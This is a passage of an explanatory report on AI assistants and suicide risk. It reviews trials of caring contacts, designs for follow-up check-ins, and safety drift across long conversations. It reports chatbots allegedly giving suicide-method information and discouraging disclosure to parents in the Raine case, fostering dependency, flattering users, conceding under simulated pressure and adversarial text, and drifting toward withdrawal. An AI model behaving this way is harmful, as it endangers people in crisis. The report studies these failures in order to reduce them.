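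Vaiva's group then tested an algorithm for choosing the one to five contacts each person should receive. This 2018 trial was much larger, with 493 people in the contact group and 494 in the comparison group. Homan and colleagues list it as ineffective, along with *Telephone contact with patients* (Cedereke, Monti and Öjehagen, 2002), which tested two calls among 216 people. In all, they list seven of the 11 trials of remote contact as ineffective.

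Follow-up calls may help only while they continue. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Telephone Follow-up and Suicide Attempts* (2016) describes a Spanish program in which people made fewer attempts during the year of calls, but the difference was no longer significant five years after discharge.

Postcards have had mixed results too. In an Iranian trial with 2,300 participants, people who received them made significantly fewer suicide attempts over a year. *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) tested postcards among 761 people who already had case managers. Homan and colleagues list that intervention as ineffective.

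The pooled data may explain some of the disagreement. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards*, a 2015 meta-analysis, found a third fewer episodes of self-harm per person in three trials of postcards or letters. Across all types of brief contact, however, the share of people who harmed themselves again was not clearly lower (odds ratio 0.87, 0.74 to 1.04). Contact may mainly help people who would otherwise return to hospital repeatedly.

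### Cards from strangers

The largest evaluation comes from the US Veterans Crisis Line. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that mailed nine cards over a year to veterans who had contacted the line. The veterans had never met the senders, who worked with the crisis line. The researchers randomly assigned 102,709 veterans to receive cards signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. The signature made no difference. In the clinician group, 7.6% attempted suicide, compared with 7.4% in the peer group.

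The researchers compared recipients with veterans who had called before the program began or had given too little information to enroll, to see whether the cards helped at all. Attempts were about equally common, at 7.7% with cards and 7.8% without (hazard ratio 1.02, 0.95 to 1.09). This comparison was not randomized, and the pandemic began shortly before the program did. But with more than 200,000 observations, a large benefit would probably have been visible.

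Reger and colleagues also report that recipients used more mental health care, but only after adjusting for the pandemic and other differences (hazard ratio 1.19). Before adjustment, 71% of recipients had an outpatient mental health visit, compared with 75% of the others. The adjustment is reasonable, but I would put less weight on this result than on the one for attempts.

### Text messages and automation

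In a 2019 trial by Comtois and colleagues among 658 US soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide, the text messages came from a person rather than a program. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)* describes 11 short texts sent over a year by a clinician who had met each participant. According to Florida Tech's *390 Military & Caring Texts*, the clinician answered distressed replies with concern and a referral, and phoned at once if a reply suggested suicidal risk.

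The texts did not improve either of the trial's main outcomes, which were current suicidal ideation and hospital stays or medical evacuations for suicide risk. However, 9% of the people who received them attempted suicide, compared with 15% of those who did not. In the University of Washington's *It doesn't take much for soldiers to feel cared for*, Comtois calls this the most significant finding. The result is promising but needs another trial, because it was a secondary outcome and about 30% of participants were missing from the final assessment.

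*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of automated messages. Three Sydney hospitals enrolled 804 people who had come in after self-harm. One group received nine texts over a year. The texts addressed them by name, expressed concern and encouraged them to call a crisis team or helpline if they needed to. A program sent three fixed wordings in rotation. Recipients knew this and knew they could not reply.

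Over two years, the text group made 22% fewer hospital visits for self-harm per person (rate ratio 0.78, 0.66 to 0.91). But a similar share of each group came back at least once, 24.1% of the text group and 25.3% of the comparison group, so the benefit was confined to repeat visits by the same people. Even that benefit is uncertain, because only people assigned to the texts had to give consent and the researchers excluded those who refused, which left 373 people in the text group and 431 in the comparison group. If a few frequent visitors were among those who refused, their absence could account for much of the difference. Four people died by suicide, all in the comparison group, but that is too few to interpret.

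Other electronic contacts have done no better. Stevens and colleagues cite a trial of caring emails to US veterans that found no benefit. In *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, Shi, Sutori and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts in any randomized trial they reviewed, including one of text messages to Australian construction workers.

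People wrote all the messages in these trials, even when a program sent them. No trial appears to have tested follow-up messages written by an AI system, or check-ins in which an assistant could continue the conversation when someone replied.

### Why a short message might help

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect of follow-up contact, and each leads to a different prediction about software.

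| Explanation | Prediction for a message from software |
|---|---|
| The person feels that somebody remembers them | Little benefit unless a real person is behind the message |
| The contact makes it easier to return to care | Similar benefit, provided that the message offers a route to care that works |
| The caller helps to solve problems | No benefit from a one-way text, some from an assistant that can talk a problem through |
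| Somebody keeps assessing the risk | Benefit only if someone acts on a worrying answer |

Motto and Bostrom favored the first, believing that contact had to come from the concerned person and demand nothing in return. The trials fit this loosely, since the senders had met the recipients in San Francisco and in the military study but not in the crisis line program, but the trials also differed in many other ways. In interviews, many veterans couldn't recall who had sent the cards but could describe in detail how the cards had made them feel, so people may feel cared for without knowing the sender. However, the cards had no effect on suicide attempts, which suggests that this feeling may not be enough.

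Some of Motto's patients asked the letter writer to help them get back into treatment because they had been too embarrassed to ask anyone else. But in the WHO trial, only 5.7% of the contact group and 5.0% of the usual-care group used professional psychological services, so a return to care can't explain much of the trial's result. Phone calls may help through problem-solving and risk assessment, but Motto's San Francisco letters included neither.

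If contact makes people more willing to seek help, hospital visits are a poor measure of whether it works. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* describes a British trial of a leaflet, calls and letters in which the contact group had significantly more self-harm. Its investigators suggested that people in that group might have become more willing to come to hospital. (Homan and colleagues' table marks the same trial as effective, which looks like a mistake.) The opposite could have happened in the Sydney trial, where some people may have harmed themselves and stayed at home.

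In a planned trial with 510 veterans and service members, researchers will measure whether people who receive caring texts feel that they matter and are connected to others (protocol: *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*). Until such results are available, developers should assume that a human sender may be important.

### Three kinds of follow-up

An AI assistant could return to the subject later in the same conversation, send a message the next day, or remind the person of their own plan or appointment. The table shows how each might work. Its times and limits are judgments, because no trial has tested them.

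| | Later in the conversation | The next day | A reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The assistant mentions that it may ask again | The person opts in once they are calmer, and picks the hour and the device | The person chooses what it covers |
| Timing | At a pause within about an hour, if messages darken, and before they leave | At the chosen hour, then a few more times within a week | Before the appointment or a time they expect to be hard |
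| Wording | "Earlier you said you'd been thinking about suicide. How is that now?" | "Hello Ruth, this is the automatic message you asked for. No need to reply." | "Lunch with Colin today." |
| If the reply shows danger | Ask about intent and turn to human help | Do the same at once, in the same chat | Do the same at once, in the same chat |
| If no reply comes | Leave the crisis number on screen and don't assume that the person is safe | Send nothing more that day, as the person was told beforehand | Send nothing more |
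| How to stop | Say so; the assistant asks again only if something changes | One tap, or automatically after a week | Delete it, or let it lapse after the event |

Asking again in the same conversation is the easiest of the three to justify. Daniel, who was reluctant to call a crisis line, has texted one and moved on to a job application. He said at nine that he didn't mean to act tonight, but his intent may have changed by ten. The assistant can finish the paragraph they are working on and then ask how the suicidal thoughts are now. If he says they have eased, they can go back to the application. Asking every few messages would feel like surveillance and would probably teach him to deny the thoughts.

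An app can send a next-day message only if it is able to contact the user first. Follow-up should start early. Stevens and colleagues note that a third of repeat attempts happen within 30 days of leaving hospital, yet the first text in their own trial came after a month. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* describes a trial that sends texts much more often, daily for three days and then weekly, and lets staff write individual replies.

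The follow-up message has to be truthful about who is sending it. When a hospital texts "we hope things are going well," the staff who treated the person could mean it. A language model does nothing between sessions, so "I've been thinking about you" would be false. The message should also open a chat in which the assistant has a record of the night before. Otherwise, if Ruth answers "worse," the assistant might cheerfully ask what she means.

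Reminders depend least on who sends them. Ruth plans to tell Colin about her suicidal thoughts when they have lunch on Monday, and a reminder that morning could keep her from putting it off. Reminders can also help people get to appointments. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* cites research in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after leaving the hospital. A reminder won't help someone who is afraid of the clinic or can't get there, so if Ruth misses an appointment, the assistant can ask what got in the way and help her rebook.

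### What could go wrong

A check-in can increase reliance on the assistant, because every message brings the person back to it. Motto's letters never came more than once a month and became rarer over time, while an assistant could write every morning indefinitely. A fixed end date limits that reliance, but having another person check in is better still. Before Ruth goes to bed, the assistant can help her text Bev to ask for a call tomorrow. Bev can hear how Ruth sounds, and can come round if Ruth doesn't answer. The automatic message is then a fallback for people who have nobody to ask.

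Other people may also see a follow-up message. A notification that mentions suicide could appear on a locked phone at work, on a family tablet, or in front of a violent partner. The text messages sent in trials often included a crisis number, which is useful to the recipient but could reveal the crisis to anyone else who sees it. The notification should therefore be neutral, the number should appear inside the chat, and the person should choose which device receives the message.

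The most serious risk is that a check-in leads someone to believe they are being monitored when they aren't. If an assistant writes "I'll check on you tomorrow", Ruth may reasonably expect someone to notice if she doesn't answer, so she might not ask Bev to call. When she opts in, the assistant should explain that the message is automatic, that no person will be watching for her reply, and that nobody will send help if she doesn't answer. An arrangement such as Trusted Contact is a separate choice, and opting in to check-ins should not enroll her in one.

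Companies also have a commercial reason to bring people back. When someone opens the app from a check-in, that counts as engagement, and a lonely person at risk is likely to open a notification that sounds caring. Some people would still welcome a check-in, and it can be useful whatever the company's motive. But the company should keep check-ins free of advertising and product news, leave them out of its usage targets, and never restart them to win back someone who has left.

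Gratitude for follow-up messages doesn't show that they work. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an SMS-Based Brief Contact Intervention*, Maple, Bhullar and colleagues found that people bereaved by suicide valued supportive texts, but called for a larger trial to show whether the texts work. A low opt-out rate is also weak evidence. Only 70 of more than 94,000 veterans opted out of the crisis line's cards, but others who didn't want the cards may have thrown them away because that took less effort than opting out.

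### The transfer test for follow-up contact

Like many of an assistant's users, the people in Motto and Bostrom's trial had turned down treatment, but they had also just been in a psychiatric hospital, which most users have not. The veterans who contacted a crisis line may be a closer match, and the cards they were sent had no apparent effect on suicide attempts. The evidence for young people is mixed. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* (Howe, Andreasen and colleagues, 2026) found a reduction in suicidal outcomes in eight of 24 studies, but it excluded fully automated interventions.

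Researchers do not yet know whether the effect depends on a human sender. The Sydney trial gives some reason to think automated texts can help, but those texts came from a health service that had treated the recipients.

Software can send a message on time more reliably than a busy clinician can. Handling the reply is harder, because a one-word answer may be the only sign of danger. A dull message does little harm, but one that reveals private information could expose the recipient to violence. Someone who wrongly believes that help is coming could die waiting for it.

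In the WHO trial, the person making the call could hear that something was wrong and refer the patient for more help. If a user doesn't reply to an automatic message, nobody notices unless the company has assigned someone to check. An assistant can already follow up within a conversation and send reminders the user has requested. Companies should offer next-day check-ins only to people who opt in, as part of a study with human oversight, and should not advertise them as suicide prevention.

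## How safety behavior changes over a long conversation

Asking about suicide again later in a conversation helps only if the assistant handles the answer as carefully as it would have earlier. ChatGPT may not always do so, according to OpenAI, the company that makes it. In its blog post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

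In OpenAI's example, a person's first mention of suicidal intent correctly leads ChatGPT to recommend a hotline, but much later in a lengthy exchange it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. Microsoft had similarly found in 2023 that longer conversations with its Bing chatbot were more likely to stray from the intended tone, and it temporarily capped their length, as Morrin (2026) recounts in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*.

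These are examples of safety drift, which is any change in an assistant's safety behavior as a conversation gets longer. An assistant can also drift towards withdrawal. For example, the model that Judd and colleagues tested became less likely to invite people to keep talking.

### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published its post on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. OpenAI did not name the lawsuit in the post, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share more now instead of waiting for its next major update.

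The Raines allege that Adam began talking to ChatGPT about his mental health in November 2024 and about suicide in January 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his parents know about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's executives knew of safety problems with GPT-4o, the model he used, and released it anyway to beat competitors.

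In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company's lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it.

The company also blames "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Its terms of use forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many claims over content that other people provide. According to The Decoder, the company says the complaint quotes only selected excerpts, and it has given the court the full transcripts under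 seal.

ChatGPT could have made the 100 referrals and still given dangerous replies in between, much as in OpenAI's own example. Determining whether its behavior changed over time would require reading all the replies in order, but the public has seen only excerpts. The chats also went on for months, so drift within a single session could explain only part of any change.

The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026) grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI from four counties. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could be assigned. In seven of the other cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fostered dependency by remembering intimate details, acting like a human, flattering users and insisting on continuing the conversation.

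*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private cases, filed in San Francisco on October 14, which the lawyers expect to join the same proceeding. On the same day, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Florida had already sued in June. At the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described it as an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

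### More replies mean more chances to fail

A conversation can become more likely to include an unsafe reply as it gets longer, even if the assistant's behavior doesn't change. Suppose each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before it. The chance that the first *n* replies are all safe is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 10% over 20 replies and 63% over 200.

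When an assistant drifts towards harmful compliance, its failure rate rises as the conversation goes on, whereas at a constant rate the two-hundredth reply is as safe as the first. The table compares the constant rate with one that rises steadily from 0.5% at the first reply to 1.5% at the two-hundredth.

| Replies so far | Chance of at least one failure, constant rate | Chance of at least one failure, rising rate |
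|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 39% | 53% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |

After 20 replies, nobody could tell the two assistants apart. Even after 200 replies, a company that knew only how many conversations had gone wrong couldn't tell whether its model was failing more often as conversations went on or had a higher constant failure rate. It would have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations.

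The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is probably wrong. One bad reply may make the next more likely, and some people's messages are harder to answer well than others'. Fewer than 63% of conversations would then contain a failure, but each of those would contain several, which would be worse for the people affected.

Later messages may also be harder to answer. Someone who began by discussing a breakup may now be writing about suicide, which would be hard for an assistant to respond to at any point in a conversation. A fair test of drift therefore keeps the final message the same and changes only the conversation before it.

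The distinction affects what a developer should fix. If the model doesn't drift, the failure rate would have to fall from one reply in 200 to about one in 1,900 to reduce the risk of at least one failure over 200 replies to 10%. If the model does drift, the developer also needs a safeguard that keeps working as the conversation grows, as discussed in "Keeping track of risk over several hours".

### Why a model's behavior might change

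The model's training stays fixed during a conversation, but the text it works from grows with every turn. The growing text could plausibly change its safety behavior in five ways. Researchers have measured parts of each, but much of the link to suicidal crises is inference.

| Mechanism | Possible result in a crisis | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early text loses influence | A disclosure at nine barely affects a reply at eleven | Indirectly measured for instructions, inferred for disclosures |
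| The model continues the pattern of its own replies | Thirty agreeable replies make another one more likely | Measured in deliberate attacks, inferred for ordinary users |
| The model accommodates the user | Its replies take on the person's hopeless view of life | Measured as a general tendency, inferred as a cause of drift |
| The model takes on a larger role | It promises to watch over the person every night | Observed in simulated conversations, with the cause inferred |
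| The software cuts or condenses old text | The model no longer receives the disclosure | Certain when it happens, but its effect on crisis replies is inferred |

The standing instructions in a system prompt show this loss of influence most clearly. If the instructions are 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes) and the first message is 50, the instructions make up 95% of what the model receives. After another 30,000 tokens of conversation, they make up about 3%.

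Instructions can keep their influence even when they make up a smaller share of the text, because language models have a mechanism called attention that gives more weight to the text most relevant to the next word. But the model has much more other text to weigh alongside them. The same could happen with a user's earlier disclosure. Daniel mentioned suicidal thoughts at nine and has since moved on to a job application. If he writes at eleven that he won't be needing the job anyway, an assistant that gives little weight to the earlier disclosure may reply with career advice.

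Models also pick up patterns from the conversation itself, which is called in-context learning. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models gave material in the conversation more weight as it accumulated, sometimes enough to override patterns from training. In deliberate attacks on safety training, models were more likely to reproduce a behavior when their context window contained more examples of it. People in a crisis are not usually trying to defeat an assistant's safeguards, but Nicholls and colleagues think the same process may occur whatever the user intends.

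This process could contribute to harmful compliance or to withdrawal, although none of these studies tested that. An assistant that has spent an hour agreeing with someone may go on agreeing, while one that has sent five short referrals may send a sixth.

Accommodation, which researchers call sycophancy, takes at least two forms. The model may openly praise or agree with the user, or it may gradually mirror the user's view of the world. The second form is harder to notice and probably more dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts, because it can look like empathy. If Ruth writes that nobody would miss her, the assistant can acknowledge how lonely she feels without accepting that Colin and Bev wouldn't miss her.

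The same warmth can lead to a larger role for the chatbot. In real chat logs that Nicholls and colleagues cite, the model often responded in kind when users expressed attachment, and much longer conversations followed. This doesn't establish that the model's replies prolonged the conversations, because someone who feels attached to a chatbot is likely to write more anyway.

Cutting old text used to be a problem within minutes. The original ChatGPT could take in 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which is about 16 turns at the average length in Nicholls and colleagues' test conversation. A window of 128,000 tokens would hold nearly 500 turns of that length, and some models can now take in more than a million tokens. An evening's conversation usually fits, so cutting is unlikely to be the main cause of drift within one session unless a product condenses text early to save money. Cutting matters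 more when a conversation continues for weeks or depends on notes from earlier sessions.

### Recognizing suicidal thoughts after 200 turns

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether a long conversation makes suicidal ideation harder to recognize. The preregistered study used 400 statements, checked by clinicians, some containing suicidal ideation and some not. The researchers inserted them at depths of 0 to 200 turns in eight transcripts, five from real psychotherapy and three synthetic.

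Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement contained suicidal ideation. The same statements appeared at different depths in the conversation, so a drop in performance could not come from harder statements later on. It also could not come from longer conversations giving more chances to fail, because each decision counted once.

Kalinich and colleagues scored the answers with F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Donnelly and colleagues used a weighted form of the same measure for safety plans. Suppose that 200 of the 400 statements contained suicidal ideation. A reader who caught 172 of them, missed 28 and raised 28 false alarms would score 0.86.

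The clinicians' average score was 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 turns. Models from every family got worse as conversations grew longer. Larger and newer models did better overall, but they also declined.

Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at spotting suicidal ideation in 200-turn transcripts. The decline still matters, because a developer who tests a model only on single messages may overestimate its accuracy in long conversations.

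The researchers next tested 12 of the best models at up to 1,500 turns, with different kinds of conversation before the statement. The changes in F1 depended on what the conversation contained, not only on its length. F1 dropped most after adversarial text, which is designed to undermine a model's safety training.

Restating the instructions helped more in therapy transcripts than after adversarial text. In therapy transcripts, it raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered a median of 89% of the loss. After adversarial text, the median gain was 0.08 and the median recovery was 38%. Dividing the gains by the recovery rates suggests original losses of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21, though dividing medians gives only an approximation.

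In therapy transcripts, accuracy recovered strongly after a reminder of the task, which is the best evidence that instructions lose influence as text accumulates. If the models had become unable to understand the statements, the reminder should not have restored most of their accuracy. Accuracy recovered less after adversarial text, which suggests that such text does more than weaken the instructions' influence.

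The study provides less evidence about whether models forget earlier disclosures. It tested whether a model recognizes a statement after a long stretch of other text, but an assistant talking to Daniel at eleven also has to connect what he writes with what he disclosed at nine. A lower F1 could mean more missed statements, more false alarms or both.

The task was also easier in one respect than an ordinary chat, because the models were instructed to look for suicidal ideation. An assistant helping with a job application would have to notice it while working on something else. Better recognition also doesn't guarantee a better reply, as Goel and colleagues found with their labels.

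### Twenty exchanges with a simulated patient

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots' replies rather than recognition. The researchers used a language model to simulate 50 patients with problems such as panic disorder, substance use and paranoia. Each simulated patient talked to three chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3) for up to 20 exchanges, each consisting of one message and one reply.

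After every reply, the language model that played the patient also judged whether the chatbot had crossed a boundary set out in the patient's profile, and the conversation ended at the first violation. Violations included promising that everything would definitely be fine, acting as a doctor or caseworker, presenting itself as the person's main support, endorsing a harmful belief and condoning self-harm.

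The patients pressured the chatbot in two ways. In one, they followed a planned path from everyday worries to more demanding requests, regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, they adapted to each reply and pressed wherever the chatbot had begun to give in.

| | Planned path | Adaptive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a breach | 87.3% | 88% |
| Average exchange at which the breach came | 9.21 | 4.64 |
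| Breaches that were promises of certainty | 56.5% | 48.5% |

Promises of certainty were the most common breach under both kinds of pressure. Of all breaches, 20.5% involved a professional role and 12.1% involved dependence or exclusivity. Replies that condoned self-harm were less common. Someone whose suicidal intent is rising could take a promise such as "you will definitely be fine" as a reason not to seek help, even though it may seem minor compared with condoning self-harm.

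The breach rates alone do not establish drift, because a constant 9.8% chance of a breach at each exchange would also produce one in 87.3% of conversations within 20 exchanges. At that constant rate, the average breach would come at about exchange 7.3. On the planned path it came at 9.21, so the risk per exchange must have been higher later in the conversation. But the planned path also became more demanding as it went on, which could explain the rise without any change in the chatbot.

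Under adaptive pressure, the same chatbots gave way in about half as many exchanges, before much text had accumulated. Conversation length alone is less able to explain this result. What the person asks for and how hard they press can evidently matter more than how long the conversation has lasted. An assistant could therefore fail in the first ten minutes of a crisis, and a developer concerned only with long conversations would miss that failure.

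The simulated patients were trying to produce a breach, and the criteria were so strict that a single overconfident sentence could count as one, so these figures don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong. The researchers checked the recorded breaches by hand for 20 of the patients. They found more breaches in Chinese than in English, so a safety result in one language may not hold in another.

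When a user shows signs of self-harm, Cheng and colleagues recommend de-escalating, changing the topic and offering human help. Offering human help is sound, but changing the topic seems a poor choice when someone has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, because it could easily become the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues describe.

### When a longer history made models safer

Nicholls and colleagues studied delusions rather than suicide, but they came closer than Cheng and colleagues to isolating the effect of the conversation itself. They gave five models the same history and the same new messages, so any difference in their responses came from how each model handled them.

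The conversation history had 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens. In it, a researcher talked to GPT-5.0 Instant while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had adopted a name, described itself as conscious and was helping Lee collect evidence for his belief. The researchers tested each model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

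GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies overall, and their replies tended to get worse as the history grew. Some replies confirmed Lee's belief, some added new ideas to it, and others tried to reduce harm while accepting that the belief was true. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer replies, and the longer history led them to intervene more strongly.

The safer models often drew on their relationship with Lee. They acknowledged that their earlier replies had been wrong, so that the change would not feel like a betrayal. This also seems useful in a suicidal crisis. If an assistant has spent an hour agreeing that Ruth is a burden, a sudden hotline message could seem cold, but admitting the mistake would explain why its tone has changed.

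All five models could take in at least 128,000 tokens, so the 30,000-token history fit in full. Given the same full conversation, the riskier models got worse and the safer ones improved. Nicholls and colleagues describe the difference as whether a model treats the earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence to evaluate." More context gives a model both more to imitate and more evidence that something is wrong.

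The study used only one conversation with one fictional man. The models had not written the replies attributed to them, and a safer model might never have let the conversation reach that point. Newer models have since replaced most of the five tested. The GPT-4o version was the original May 2024 release, so the results can't show how ChatGPT behaved in the Raine case.

Some evidence also suggests that a company can reduce drift when the subject is suicide. Morrin describes a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, which covered suicide and requests for self-harm instructions in conversations of up to 40 turns. With the August version of GPT-5, the share of desirable replies fell as the number of earlier messages rose. With the October version, the share was more stable. OpenAI tested its own models, and a person could reach 40 turns in one short evening. Still, the comparison suggests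 that long conversations don't inevitably cause the decline OpenAI had admitted in August.

A long conversation can also change the person, even if every reply is safe. Morrin lists lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can occur without any overtly unsafe text. Researchers don't yet know how often chatbots cause these harms, because people who are already sleepless or lonely may use chatbots more. If Ruth is still typing at three in the morning, even a perfect safety score for the assistant's replies would not show that she had missed a night's sleep or decided not to ring Bev.

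## Keeping track of risk over several hours

An assistant can have a whole evening's conversation in its context window and still fail to connect a late request with something the person disclosed at the start. Companies can make this less likely by adding software around the model. The table lists seven such measures, and a product can combine several.

| Measure | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
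|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instructions | The safety instructions in the system prompt | Software inserts them again near the latest message | A reply written with the instructions close by | They contain nothing about this person |
| Separate classifier | The whole conversation, or only recent messages | A second program looks for signs of risk | A banner, a stricter mode or a flag for reviewers | It misses hints and flags fiction |
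| Routing | A flag from the classifier | Software passes the conversation to a safer model | A reply from the new model | The new model continues the old one's mistakes |
| Safety summary | Earlier messages about risk | A model writes a short note | Context for later replies | The note is wrong or out of date |
| Scheduled re-check | The time since the last question about suicide | Software prompts the assistant to ask again | A question to the person | The person gets tired of it and says no |
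| Break reminder | The length of the session | A timer triggers a fixed message | A suggestion to pause | The person dismisses it |
| Session limit | The length of the session | Software ends the chat | No further replies | Support stops in the middle of a crisis |

### Repeated instructions and separate classifiers

The simplest measure is to repeat the instructions. When Kalinich and colleagues tried this, models regained most of the accuracy they had lost in long therapy transcripts. But a reminder to watch for suicidal thoughts doesn't include what this person disclosed two hours ago. And if every message comes with an instruction to give a crisis number, the assistant may give it every time, so the reminder should also cover what to do once the person has the number.

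A separate classifier doesn't rely on the assistant's own judgment. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. A fast first stage flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flagged message. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

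The researchers audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Another language model screened them all, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that it flagged but the classifier did not. They confirmed that 80 of these involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The classifier had caught 456 of the flagged conversations, so if all 456 were genuine, it missed about 15% of the genuine cases. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed. Both safeguards failed in the other three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Two imperfect safeguards can evidently miss fewer cases together than either would alone, as long as they don't fail on the same messages.

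One user had explained a private code of symbols and colors for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When they later used only the code, the classifier did not flag it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. A classifier would be less likely to miss this if it processed the whole conversation or kept a running record. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a compact record of what has been disclosed so far, changes of subject, and whether the assistant's refusals are softening.

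Ash's five turns of closer monitoring also look too short for a suicidal crisis. Someone typing quickly could finish them in a few minutes, but suicidal intent can stay high for hours. A new flag could restart the monitoring, but a person who has changed the subject may not trigger one.

Ash's classifier checks only what the user writes, although the assistant's replies can also reveal a problem. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined replies in a set of conversations about delusions. After a reply that reinforced the user's attachment to the chatbot, the next reply was about 7.3 times as likely as usual to do the same. For replies in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions, the ratio was 3.6. At these ratios, a problem that normally appears in 2% of replies would, after appearing once, have a 7% to 15% chance of appearing in the next reply. Some of this increase may occur because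 the user stays on the same subject, but one bad reply is still a good reason to check those that follow.

More sensitive detection also creates more work for reviewers. In the first half of the Ash audit, clinicians reviewed 276 conversations and found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 231 of them. The team raised the threshold for the second half because the clinicians couldn't keep up. But a threshold that is too high can let harmful content through. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that when ChatGPT failed to block such content, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated its severity.

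### Passing the conversation to another model

By October 2025, OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It did not publish separate figures on how much this helped. The safer model receives the earlier conversation, including any bad replies, and may respond in the same way.

Anthropic tested how well its newer models recover when they take over a conversation partway through from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled it badly. The test used real conversations that users had shared, in which they expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

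Newer models have since replaced all three, but the differences among them suggest that how well routing works depends on the receiving model's ability to change course. The new model should acknowledge any earlier mistake, as the safer models did in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, and should probably handle the rest of the session. If the software switched back after one calm message, the manner of the replies would change from one to the next.

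### OpenAI's safety summaries

A safety summary is a short, temporary note of earlier risk signals that an assistant consults later, even in a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) describes how ChatGPT uses them. A model trained for safety reasoning writes notes on facts from earlier conversations that might matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and they are separate from the memory that personalizes its replies.

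OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but doesn't disclose how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation might be relevant and how long the model should take it into account. The announcement doesn't mention any way for users to see or correct notes about them.

OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on its own tests of difficult cases:

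| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no baseline rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, it could have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. If it means that unsafe responses fell by half, the share of safe ones could have gone from 90% to 95%. In these examples, between 5% and 40% of responses would still be unsafe. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but that figure came from an earlier test and can't serve as the baseline.

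The gains also can't be credited to the notes alone, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully at the same time. That training may explain much of the 50%, because within a single conversation the model usually still has the original messages.

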